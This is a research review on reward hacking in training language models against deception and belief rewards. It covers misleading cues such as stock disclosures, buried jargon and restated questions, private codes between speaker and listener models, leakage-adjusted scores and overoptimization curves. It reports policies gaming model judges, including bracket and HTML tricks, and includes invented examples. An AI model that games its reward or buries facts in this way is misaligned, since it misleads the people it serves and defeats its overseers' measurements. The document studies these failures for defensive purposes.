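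A second set of habits comes from training for honesty. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a lie detector that reads a model's internal activations and flags suspicious replies. Flagged replies go to a simulated labeler that prefers the truth, and the rest go to one that usually prefers an undetected lie. A reward model learns from these preferences, and the policy trains against it. The researchers asked GPT-4o to look for stylistic patterns in the results.

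The smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, opened nearly every reply with "Unfortunately", followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose". Many of these replies were truthful, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a style that scores well whatever the content. The Llama models showed only mild patterns, such as opening with "Certainly" or closing with an offer of more information.

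That's plausible, since a truthful reply in this dataset often has to reveal something unwelcome, and the phrase would have accompanied honesty in the training examples. But the phrase may not have come from reinforcement learning. The researchers kept the policy at a KL divergence of about 0.15 from a reference model that they had already fine-tuned on preferred replies. If that figure is for whole replies, most of the reference model's replies must already have opened with the phrase. If it is an average per token, reinforcement learning could have introduced it.

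Neither experiment based its reward on the reader's beliefs. The most similar studies that did so trained models to persuade, and the habits they report sound fairly respectable. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trained models to shift the beliefs of simulated receivers. Its case studies suggest that the models learned to stress causal links, anticipate counterarguments and handle weak evidence more carefully. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), the reward came from probing the beliefs of the model being persuaded. The policy learned to find out its target's position before arguing, and its advantage carried over to target models it had not trained with.

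These tactics might well work on people. A persuasion reward also differs from a deception reward because it is given for moving a belief in the desired direction, whether or not that belief is true. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) attributes reward hacking in persuasion training to an objective that rewards belief change without specifying how to achieve it. A deception reward doesn't specify how to change beliefs either.

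### Kinds of cue

The cues below could all raise a deception reward without informing anyone. None of the evidence comes from a policy trained on such a reward.

| Cue | Best evidence that it affects a model's output or score | Do people respond to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence words and percentages | Untrained models compared with human norms | Yes, but they read the words differently |
| Stock disclosures | Policy trained on an honesty score | Unknown |
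| Restated questions and answers | Policy trained on a quality score; untrained models | To repeated claims, yes |
| Length and layout | Policy trained on a quality score | Yes |
| Hints at what the reader knows | Untrained models | If they know the fact too |

People use and understand the word "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%, according to the studies reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025). Language models rank probability words much as people do but tend to assign them higher probabilities, and *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found the largest gap for "possible". A small gap can flip a yes-or-no belief report. If a seller writes that some traffic noise is possible, and the model reader takes this to mean 52%, ten points above the human average, it will report that the buyer thinks the street is noisy, while the average buyer thinks it is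 probably quiet.

Other phrases may be even less predictable. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists a mean probability of 1.0 for "pretty sure" but 0.68 for "almost certain", slightly below "I think". Many phrases in the list share the same value, so some averages may rest on few cases. An explicit percentage removes the ambiguity but gives the reader a number to copy, whether or not the seller has grounds for it. Numbers can sway people too. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who judged claims without knowing the sources sometimes took the mere presence of statistics as a sign of credibility. A confident tone can also mislead both models and people, which is why LACIE's designers tested their model on people.

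In most text, the stock phrase "I must disclose" comes before bad news, so a model reader may report that the buyer has learned something bad even if the rest of the sentence is empty: "I must disclose that, as with any home, the location has aspects to consider." The phrase might make a person wary, but she might equally skip it as boilerplate. Hollinsworth and colleagues' result shows that a policy can settle on such an opening, but not how people respond to it.

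Restating the question as part of an answer, as in "No, the street is not quiet", helps both the reader and the buyer. It becomes a problem when the seller restates the question without answering it. "On whether the neighborhood is quiet, I want to be completely open with you" repeats the reader's question almost word for word but gives no information about noise. Wan and colleagues added a similar line to the top of a passage, and it worked on their models. Repeating a claim can also sway people, who tend to find a statement truer if they have heard it before (the illusory truth effect). The parenthetical alternatives that Gandhi and colleagues saw could appear here too. If the seller calls the street "lively (or, for light sleepers, loud)", the reader can pick out the accurate "loud" while the buyer picks out the more pleasant "lively".

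A long message can sway people in a way that can be mistaken for informing them. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports on a study in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political topics with 19 language models. The models persuaded people mostly through the amount of information they gave, even when some of it was false. So a long message may well change a buyer's overall opinion of a house, but she may not take in a particular fact from the middle of it. People also read less when they are given an explanation. In the study of claims and evidence, 83% of participants who got no explanation from the AI opened every document, against 55% and 57% in the two groups that got one. A seller's cheerful opening summary might likewise lead a buyer to read less of the rest. There is less evidence on layout, though participants in that study did mention format as one of the things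 they judged by.

The last kind of cue relies on the reader's own knowledge. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), incomplete evidence acted as a hint and slightly raised a language model's confidence. Unreliable evidence also helped the model reach correct answers, but the model's confidence didn't reflect how unreliable the evidence was. So a fragment that would leave a person guessing may let a model reader fill in the rest. These hints use public knowledge rather than a private code between models.

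*Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) trains a model to search for documents and scores its progress by the probability that a frozen copy of the model assigns to the correct answer. The copy sees only the question and the documents, because if it also saw the reasoning of the model being trained, that model could raise its score by hinting at candidate answers even when the search had failed. The paper gives this as a reason for the design and does not report that it happened. A deception reward cannot use the same fix, because it has to score the seller's own words.

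### A buried disclosure

The following message is invented, as are the reactions to it. The buyer has asked whether the neighborhood is quiet, and assumes that it is. The seller replies:

> Thanks for your message! You asked about the neighborhood. People tend to stay on this street, and the owners raised three children there. The best bakery in town is five minutes away, there's a park at the corner, and the school has a new gym. Here are a few details for your file: the furnace dates from 2019, the roof is under warranty until 2031, the lot lies inside the 65 dB DNL contour of the county airport, the water heater is electric, and trash pickup is on Tuesdays. The kitchen gets the morning sun. Would Saturday at eleven suit you?

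DNL is a day-night average of noise, and US federal guidelines generally treat homes as incompatible with aircraft noise at 65 decibels DNL or above. A language model's training data probably includes this many times, so the model reports that the buyer now believes the neighborhood is noisy. With one fact and one message, belief misalignment is (0 − 1)/1 = −1, the best possible score. A seller who had opened with "Planes fly low over the house all day" would have received the same score.

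Suppose ten hurried buyers read the message on their phones, and eight still think the area is quiet. The message then scores −0.2 on average, even though it is true and complete.

Two edits would show what the reader was responding to. The first is to delete the clause about the airport and ask again. If the answer changes to "quiet", the clause alone produced the reported belief. The second is to move the clause to the top and replace "65 dB DNL contour" with "loud aircraft noise". If the reader's answer stays the same but far more buyers now say "noisy", the reader had been treating the original clause as full disclosure when most people missed it or didn't understand it. Testing the move and the rewording separately would show whether the problem was the position or the jargon.

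## Messages that a model can decode and people cannot

The clause about the airport contour is in English, and a patient buyer could look it up. Training can also produce messages that inform a model but that people cannot interpret. Researchers have measured this most directly in reference games.

In a reference game, a speaker and a listener see the same few pictures, but only the speaker knows which one is the target and which are distractors. The speaker sends a message and earns a reward if the listener picks the target. Blind guessing succeeds 50% of the time with two pictures and 10% of the time with ten. Researchers can also give a person the same message and pictures as the model listener, then compare their success rates without asking anyone how clear or honest the message seemed.

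The house task is much like a reference game in which the simulated reader is the listener and the 32 candidates are the possible combinations of the task's five yes-or-no facts.

### Three kinds of drift

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, used cartoon scenes of two children, Mike and Jenny, with about six captions per scene. The listener chose between two pictures. When the pictures looked alike, human listeners were right 81% of the time with a random caption of the target, and 97% of the time when a human speaker had picked the caption while seeing both pictures (50 rounds each). A fluent, true English caption therefore doesn't always identify the target, which leaves room for training to improve accuracy.

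The researchers trained several speakers, each with a listener model that learned alongside it. People then took the listener's place for 400 rounds per speaker, in sessions that mixed messages from similar speakers so that nobody could get used to one speaker's habits. These are the success rates on the pairs that looked alike:

| Speaker | Trained listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| Code invented from scratch | 98% | 50% |
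| Captioning model, not trained on the game | 77% | 78% |
| Captioning model fine-tuned on the reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Captioning and the game learned together | 94% | 71% |
| Frozen captioning model, plus a learned chooser among 20 of its captions | 92% | 81% |
| The same, with a chooser that predicts the listener's pick | 83% | 86% |

Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a speaker's language can diverge from English. One is structural drift, a loss of grammar and fluency, which they measure by the log probability that a general language model gives the message. This was about −9 for the captioning model. Fine-tuning on the reward alone lowered it to −442 and produced messages that began "it is camping camping".

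Semantic drift means the words no longer fit the picture, as when one speaker used "tree" for the ground. The measures here are the message's log probability under a model that is also given the target, and the message's overlap with human captions.

Pragmatic drift is a difference between what people take a message to mean and the meaning the speaker relies on. Lazaridou and colleagues estimate it by subtracting people's success rate from the trained listener's. It is the only one of the three measures that requires human participants.

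The KL penalty restored most of the grammar, bringing the log probability back to about −12. But people still succeeded only 69% of the time, down from 78% with the captioning model before any training on the game, while the trained listener's success rose by two points.

### What grounding repaired

A translation game lets researchers follow the drift word by word. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) chained two translation models, one from French to English and one from that English to German. The first model's reward was the log probability that the second gave to the correct German sentence, and the second model kept learning too. The reward did not depend on the quality of the English. Because they had human translations of every sentence, they could track both the English and the German with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation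 from 0 to 100.

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None on the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second model only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models, reward alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, plus a reward for probable English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, plus rewards for probable English and for matching an image | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With the reward alone, the German improved by 8 points while the English got worse by nearly 15. Most of the improvement didn't require the drift in the English, because training only the second model gave 6 of the 8 points. In one run, the first model used "punk" for a child in 15 of the 35 sentences where the human translation had "child", and the second model could turn it into the correct German word, *Kind*. Nothing in the training data connects "punk" with children, so this meaning must have developed during the game.

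Rewarding probable English restored much of the grammar, but some of these substitutions remained, and the model began adding stray quotation marks, which are common in text collections. Lee and colleagues then added a reward for grounding. Each sentence in their data describes a photograph, so a separate model scored how well the English matched the photograph. With both extra rewards, they no longer found any cases like "punk". Grounding without the reward for probable English hardly helped (14.20). Even with their best combination, which used a language model trained on image captions, the English scored 26.24, slightly below its starting score.

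These networks were small by today's standards, and nobody tested how well people understood the English. Still, the repair suggests that a deception reward would need two similar parts. A KL penalty would serve roughly the same purpose as the reward for probable English. In place of grounding, a model that has not been trained with the seller would check that the seller's sentences are true of the house. This check would catch "quiet" used to mean noisy, but it would not catch the bakery answer.

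### True captions with a private meaning

Lazaridou and colleagues also removed structural and semantic drift altogether by letting the speaker choose only among the human captions of the target, so every message was fluent and true. The speaker learned which caption to choose based on the success of a listener that was also learning. They then varied how much else the reward could change, starting with the speaker's image encoder, the network that turns a picture into numbers.

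| What the reward could change | Trained listener | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of caption | 88% | 92% | −4 |
| Choice of caption and the speaker's image encoder | 92% | 90% | +2 |
| Choice of caption and both image encoders | 96% | 88% | +8 |

In the last row, people did significantly worse than the trained listener with the same true sentences. If each human figure is based on 400 rounds, as in the main experiment, its margin of error is about three points. The eight-point gap is then very unlikely to be due to chance, but the decline in people's success from 92% to 88% is less certain.

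In one round the message was "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. People could only guess which picture was the target, but the trained listener picked correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the sentence had acquired a private meaning shared by the speaker and listener, perhaps that Mike's hat was yellow or that the target had darker pixels.

Such a code is possible because the choice of caption carries information beyond what the caption states. Suppose the speaker mentions the hat when the target is the darker picture and the tree when it is the lighter one. A listener that has learned this habit can identify the target without looking for a hat. Both captions are true, so checking the grammar or truth of each message would not reveal the code. A choice among five captions can carry up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and identifying one of two pictures takes only 1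 bit.

People also form pacts about what words mean. *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication* (Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a patient who first describes a medicine bottle to a nurse at length, and after a week just asks for the "back meds". The nurse understands because she heard the longer description. A house buyer who meets the seller once has had no chance to learn such shorthand.

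The harm to people was modest in this experiment. Their 88% was better than the 81% they got from captions picked at random, so the speaker's training helped them, though less than one would infer from the listener's 96%. The speaker also had no reason to mislead anyone, whereas a seller rewarded for visits has one.

### A listener that cannot learn

A speaker and a listener can develop a private code together only if both are learning. In the experiment with true captions, the listener adapted to the speaker during training, but a deception reward usually comes from a frozen reader, whose parameters never change. A frozen reader cannot learn to associate hats with dark pictures during training, so the policy can only discover that association if the reader already has it. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) draws the same distinction, stating that a fixed listener largely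 prevents semantic drift but that a speaker can still learn to exploit statistical anomalies in the listener's behavior.

Lazaridou and colleagues tested a frozen listener as well. They first trained it on human captions chosen to distinguish the target from the distractor, then froze it and used it to reward four of their speakers. Each cell gives the listener's success first and people's second:

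| Speaker | Learning listener / people | Frozen listener / people |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with a KL penalty | 79% / 69% | 81% / 75% |
| Captioning and the game learned together | 94% / 71% | 80% / 68% |
| Learned chooser | 92% / 81% | 93% / 86% |
| Chooser that predicts the listener's pick | 83% / 86% | 88% / 87% |

Freezing the listener shrank the three large gaps between its success and people's by a third to a half, but did not close them. The gaps probably arose during training, since people had previously done at least as well as the frozen listener with the captioning model's messages (78% against 73% for its most likely captions, and 77% each for sampled ones). A frozen listener's success can therefore still overstate people's. The evidence that this happens even with perfectly fluent and true messages does not extend to the frozen listener, because these runs used captions written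 by a model. Some of the remaining gap may come from clumsy or false captions.

A model can also decode another model's messages better than people can when nobody has trained the two together. Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022), in *Communication breakdown*, had an off-the-shelf captioning model describe one of ten nearly identical video frames without showing it the other nine. A frozen retrieval model then picked out the described frame correctly 27.9% of the time with these captions, and 17.4% of the time with captions that people had written specifically to tell the frames apart. The researchers then built a subset in which the retrieval model was right exactly half the time with the captioning model's captions. People given those captions were right 12.8% of the time, barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

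It's unclear how the retrieval model did it. Both systems rely on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, so the captions may have carried details that CLIP detects but people don't. The result covers only one dataset and one pair of models, but many deception rewards will probably create a similar situation by pairing a policy with a reader from the same model family.

Training against a frozen listener can also work as intended. Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, rewarded a captioning model when a frozen CLIP model could use its caption to pick the right picture out of 100. On web images, CLIP's success rose from 82.5% to 94.4%. The new captions also helped people identify pictures better than the model's earlier captions or the original human ones did. The human captions were easy to beat because many were web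 captions that make little sense out of context. For one image, the human caption was "digital art selected for the #", while the trained model wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars".

Other papers have found the same. In *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions* (2018), a stronger reward from a retrieval model also made captions more useful to people, though less fluent. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026), the reward came from a listener model that predicts where people look as they read a description. Human listeners' success rose from 75.2% to 80.0%, while the average description shrank from 15.4 words to 4.0.

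One possible reason for the difference is how hard it is to win honestly. A plain description is usually enough to pick out a picture from 99 random distractors, and training can find that strategy quickly. When the pictures are nearly identical, a plain description earns little reward, so training is more likely to settle on an odd association. If that's right, a frozen reader is safer for facts a seller can state in a few words than for subtle ones, such as how noisy a street is at different hours.

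A frozen reader with no odd associations can also cause trouble if it draws more inferences than people do. Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, simulated a game with colored shapes. Some speakers assumed a listener that takes words literally, and others assumed one that also considers what the speaker could have said instead. The second group used fewer words, and a literal listener was right 80.5% of the time with them, compared with 85.5% with the first group. A policy trained against a reader that reasons well about hints may likewise learn to leave out information that people need.

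### Drift in language models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the true-caption experiment with large language models and human listeners. The closest recent result concerns the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained small language models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on school math problems, using a reward that depended only on the final answer. They then showed parts of each model's reasoning, without the problem, to three other models and had them guess the answer the reasoning led to.

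For a Llama and a Gemma model, the outside models guessed less well with copies trained on the reward than with copies fine-tuned on worked solutions. Copies trained on the same reward from different random starts were also worse at reading each other than the fine-tuned copies were, which suggests that each run drifted in its own direction. For a Qwen model, which could already solve many of the problems, the outside models did about equally well with both kinds of copy. Sullivan and Koller conclude that models drift as they learn new behavior.

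The experiment is limited evidence about deception rewards. Its readers were models, so it doesn't show what people would have understood. Also, none of its rewards depended on the reasoning being readable, whereas a deception reward scores the text that the buyer sees. A policy would lose reward if the simulated reader couldn't decode its text, so its language can't drift far from what that reader can decode, though it can still drift away from what people can understand.

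### Correcting for an answer that leaks

Research on explanations has a similar problem, along with a partial correction. A common test of a model's explanation is whether it helps an observer predict the model's answer. But if a model explains its choice of "exhaustion" by writing that the runner is likely to be exhausted, the observer only has to copy the word. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this label leakage. Their observer, or simulator, is a language model, and their score works like this:

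1. Ask the simulator to predict the model's answer three times: from the question and the explanation, from the question alone, and from the explanation alone.
2. For each item, compute the explanation's effect, which is 1 if the simulator is right with the explanation and wrong without it, −1 if the reverse holds, and 0 otherwise.
3. Mark the explanation as leaking if the simulator is right from the explanation alone.
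4. Average the effects separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then take the mean of the two averages:

LAS = ½ × (average effect, non-leaking + average effect, leaking)

Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) can reverse the assessment of a model's explanations. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, one model's explanations let the simulator predict 93.7% of its answers, but their LAS was −15.8 points. The explanations that didn't leak the model's answer tended to mislead the simulator.

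Three of the researchers also took the simulator's role on 600 items. Of the 159 explanations that had helped the model simulator, 50 helped the human one, 104 made no difference and 5 misled it. Overall, people and models were each better at predicting their own kind's answers, by an average of 12.8 points. Hase and colleagues describe this as a degree of pragmatic drift. Part of the gap may come from practice, since they had trained the model simulator on the task but not themselves.

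A belief probe, which asks the simulated reader about each fact, can also compare the reader's answers with and without the text. Belief misalignment already includes this comparison, since it counts only changes in belief. But the leakage test can't be used unchanged, because the designer wants the seller to state the answer outright.

Hase and colleagues tried a training reward that took the simulator's probability of the right answer given the question and explanation, and subtracted its probability given the explanation alone. In the house example, with both terms weighted 0.5, "The street is noisy" would score 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. A hint that the reader can decode only with the rest of the conversation, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, would score 0.4, so the subtraction would teach the seller to be cryptic.

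For a belief probe, a text should count as leaking if the reader still reports the fact after an editor has removed every passage that would tell a person. What remains is the greeting, the stock phrases and the choice of unrelated details. Suppose a researcher tests 100 texts about noisy streets in this way, with these invented results:

| | Texts | Reader right before | Reader right after | Average effect |
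|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 12 | 78 | +82.5 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 8 | 12 | +20 points |
| All | 100 | 20 | 90 | +70 points |

The adjusted score is the mean of 82.5 and 20, or about 51 points. That's probably still too generous, because the effect in the leaking group may come entirely from cues that people don't use, though it may also come from frank statements that happened to appear next to such cues. The 20 points in the other group are a more cautious estimate, but they are based on only 20 texts. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) repeats a related criticism of the original score, that averaging can fail to correct for leakage when it is very frequent. In one of the datasets that Hase and colleagues used, about 97% of human explanations leaked, so the remaining 3% determined half the score.

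The test would also miss the airport clause. An editor who knows what a 65 dB DNL contour is would treat the clause as a disclosure and remove it. The reader would then stop reporting noise, so the text would count as non-leaking. A language model doing the editing would probably make the same mistake.

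## Overoptimization curves

Researchers use an overoptimization curve to find when in a training run the policy began to exploit the reader. Leakage tests and edits don't show this because they examine one text at a time. To draw the curve, researchers save copies of the policy (checkpoints) throughout training and score each one with both the proxy reward and the gold measure. The horizontal axis is optimization pressure, usually measured as the KL divergence from the starting policy or its square root. The vertical axis shows both scores as gains over the starting policy.

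Typically both lines rise at first, with the gold line below the proxy. Later the gold line flattens, and often falls, while the proxy keeps rising. Training starts to do harm at the peak of the gold line, because more training after that raises the policy's score but lowers what people get from it. A gap between the lines doesn't prove harm, since ordinary noise in the reader opens one from the start.

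A single score at the end of training can't locate that peak. Abdulhai and colleagues' results table has one row for each trained seller, so even if they had asked people about the PPO seller's houses, they could not have said whether an earlier checkpoint would have informed people better.

### A large reward model in place of people

Asking people to judge dozens of checkpoints is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This gold model scored 100,000 pairs of answers and labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels, then optimized a policy against each one and scored the results with the gold model.

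They optimized in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, as in the earlier examples with 100 texts. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for the best of 100. The other way was reinforcement learning with PPO. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

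reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α measures how much optimization helps and β how fast that help runs out. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying candidates, not from theory, and they note that the second probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the first using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

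Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even the larger reward models did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data brought no improvement, whereas a single pass over four times as much data did. The size of the policy mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. (They tried only these two sizes.)

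Every proxy in this setting was trained on the gold model's labels, so its errors came from too little data or too few parameters. The simulated reader in a deception reward is usually an off-the-shelf model that hasn't been trained on people's answers about what they believed. A larger model may answer questions about airport noise contours more accurately without being better at predicting which buyers know about them. The smooth improvement with size may therefore not carry over to deception rewards.

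### Where the gold score peaks

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so

d = α / (2β), and the gold score there is α² / (4β).

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so

d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gold score there is βd.

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the reinforcement learning peak is at d = e = 2.72, which is a KL divergence of 7.4 and a gold score of 1.36. The table adds a slightly smaller β and the point at which the entire gain is gone:

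| Method | β | KL divergence at the peak | Gold score at the peak | KL divergence at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| Best-of-n | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.63 | 6.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.4 | 20.1 | 1.79 | 148 |

These rows don't show which method is better, because each method has its own fitted α and β. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. The two methods look much more alike when compared against the proxy score.

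A 20% drop in β nearly triples the KL divergence at which the gold score peaks under reinforcement learning. A stopping point extrapolated from a few early checkpoints could therefore be badly wrong if the estimate of β is slightly off. The curve is flat near its peak, so a moderate overshoot lowers the gold score only slightly. With β = 0.5, a policy at twice the peak's KL divergence still has a gold score of 1.26. The flatness also makes the downturn hard to see in noisy data.

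### Does a KL penalty help?

Gao and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty and found that the weight did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The penalty did raise the proxy score at the same divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. They warn that the result could be sensitive to training settings, and they left PPO's own limit on updates in place.

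The finding makes sense if a penalty only restricts where the policy can go, because the policy still maximizes a flawed proxy within the permitted region. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly argues that the penalty limits the damage a flawed proxy can do but doesn't repair the proxy.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against small judge models, with the much larger gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, most policies eventually got the highest possible proxy score while their gold score collapsed, and adding a KL penalty didn't prevent this. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stopped training when a detector signaled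 reward hacking, which worked better than a KL penalty according to GPT-4's ratings.

By contrast, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) often found a clear benefit. It also tested a different way to limit overoptimization, gradient regularization, which steers training toward policies whose reward barely changes when their parameters change slightly. The idea is that a proxy's errors tend to be narrow spikes.

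| Task and policy size | No brake | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, 3B (win rate) | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| School math scored by a model judge, 1.5B (accuracy) | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| School math scored by a program, 0.5B (accuracy) | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

In the second row, the policy had solved 37.5% of the problems before training, so without a limit on optimization it lost nearly all of its ability to solve them. The judge gave high scores even though its prompt contained the correct answer. In a smaller version of the experiment, the policy fooled the judge with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. Giving a simulated reader the true facts would therefore not prevent the policy from exploiting it.

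These numbers don't necessarily contradict the older result, which compares policies at equal KL divergence. In the smaller version of the math experiment, accuracy without regularization peaked early and then collapsed, so early stopping would have prevented some of the loss. The first row is harder to explain this way, because those runs already used early stopping and the KL penalty still added 8.6 points. But the researchers repeated the whole procedure only for a 1.5B model, where the KL penalty's lead was smaller (27.6% against 21.7%).

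Ackermann and colleagues also plotted an overoptimization curve for a summarization task with a gold reward model. They reset the reference point for KL divergence to the current policy at regular intervals, instead of always measuring from the original policy. This gave better gold scores than any fixed penalty weight they tried. So constraining the policy can raise the gold curve, even though the ordinary KL penalty didn't in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

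### The same hump without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods train the policy directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A designer could use them to reduce deception by having a simulated reader pick the less misleading of two sales conversations.

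In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used three of these algorithms to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. The gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human one. This win rate rose and then fell as the models were allowed to diverge further from their starting point, as measured by KL divergence. When the limit on divergence was loose, the best checkpoint often came within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. Correcting for summary length, a well-known target of exploitation, didn't remove the rise and fall.

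The 1B model overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9B model overoptimized less, and hardly at all with one of the three methods. This need not contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size matters little, because in direct training the policy is also its own implicit reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape of their best-of-n formula, fit about as well. The data therefore support a rise and fall, but they aren't enough to determine which formula describes it.

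### Retraining and more data

If the proxy becomes inaccurate on the policy's new outputs, one remedy is to collect fresh labels on those outputs, retrain the proxy and continue optimizing. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that splitting a total distance d into k such rounds adds βd log k to the gold score. With β = 0.5 and d = 2.72, four rounds would add 1.88 to the original 1.36. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds and that each round starts from the previous round's policy.

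Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, 2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a policy of 410 million parameters, even smaller proxy reward models and a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at that divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Improvement slowed after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained with every method they tried.

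The best results came from pooling the labels from all rounds and restarting from the original policy each time. The formula assumes that each round continues from the last policy, but when Wolf and colleagues trained this way, the policy overoptimized in the second round and its average gold score never rose above zero again. This isn't quite a fair test, because the formula has each round cover only part of the distance, while they trained long enough in every round to overoptimize. The result is still a good reason to keep the early checkpoints.

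Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied the effect of data, for which the 2022 study had found no clean formula. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the peak by only 40%. Their fits also include a constant, however, and for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm did practically as well. They recommend letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the data.

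The rule was tested by selecting or reweighting answers from a fixed pool, not by training a policy, and a model produced all the labels. For a deception reward, the rule could matter only where designers fine-tune the reader on people's answers. If the rule holds there, a few thousand more answers from the same kinds of text probably won't move the peak very far.

Studies have found the same rise and fall with reward models, model judges and direct training, in policies of up to 8 billion parameters, but none of them measured beliefs. The evidence is weaker for the exact formulas and for the claim that a KL penalty adds nothing.

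### Drawing the curve for a deception reward

For the house task, a researcher could proceed like this:

1. Train the seller against a weak reader and save 20 or more checkpoints, with extra ones early in the run. Without a KL penalty, d grows roughly in step with the number of updates, so evenly spaced checkpoints cover the horizontal axis well.
2. Let every checkpoint sell the same set of new houses. To estimate the KL divergence, add up log [π(token) / π₀(token)] over the seller's words in each conversation and average over conversations. The buyer's words drop out, because the buyer model doesn't change.
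3. Ask the weak reader and a stronger reader from another model family what the buyer now believes about each fact, as a probability. Neither reader should see the true facts. For a few checkpoints, ask people too.
4. For each fact, plot the share of conversations that end in a false belief, with one line per reader and one for people. Leave out the division by the number of utterances, so that longer conversations can't improve the score.
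5. Repeat the whole run with several random seeds. Wolf and colleagues used eight for most of their settings.

Lower is better in this plot, so overoptimization has occurred when the line for people turns upward while the weak reader's line keeps falling. With 200 conversations per checkpoint and a false belief in 20% of them, the margin of error is between five and six percentage points, so a smaller upturn could be chance.

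Averaging over facts can hide the damage. In the following invented run, the seller learns to be frank about four facts and to bury the fifth, the noisy street, in the airport clause:

| d | Weak reader, all five facts | People, all five facts | People, noise only | People, other four facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 42% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 30% | 32% | 40% | 30% |
| 4 | 20% | 24% | 40% | 20% |
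| 6 | 11% | 21% | 53% | 13% |
| 8 | 6% | 22% | 70% | 10% |

By people's average, the checkpoint at d = 6 is the best and the one at d = 8 is barely worse. But the share of people with a false belief about noise rises from 40% to 70% between d = 4 and d = 8. If noise determines whether a buyer regrets the purchase, the best stopping point is around d = 4.

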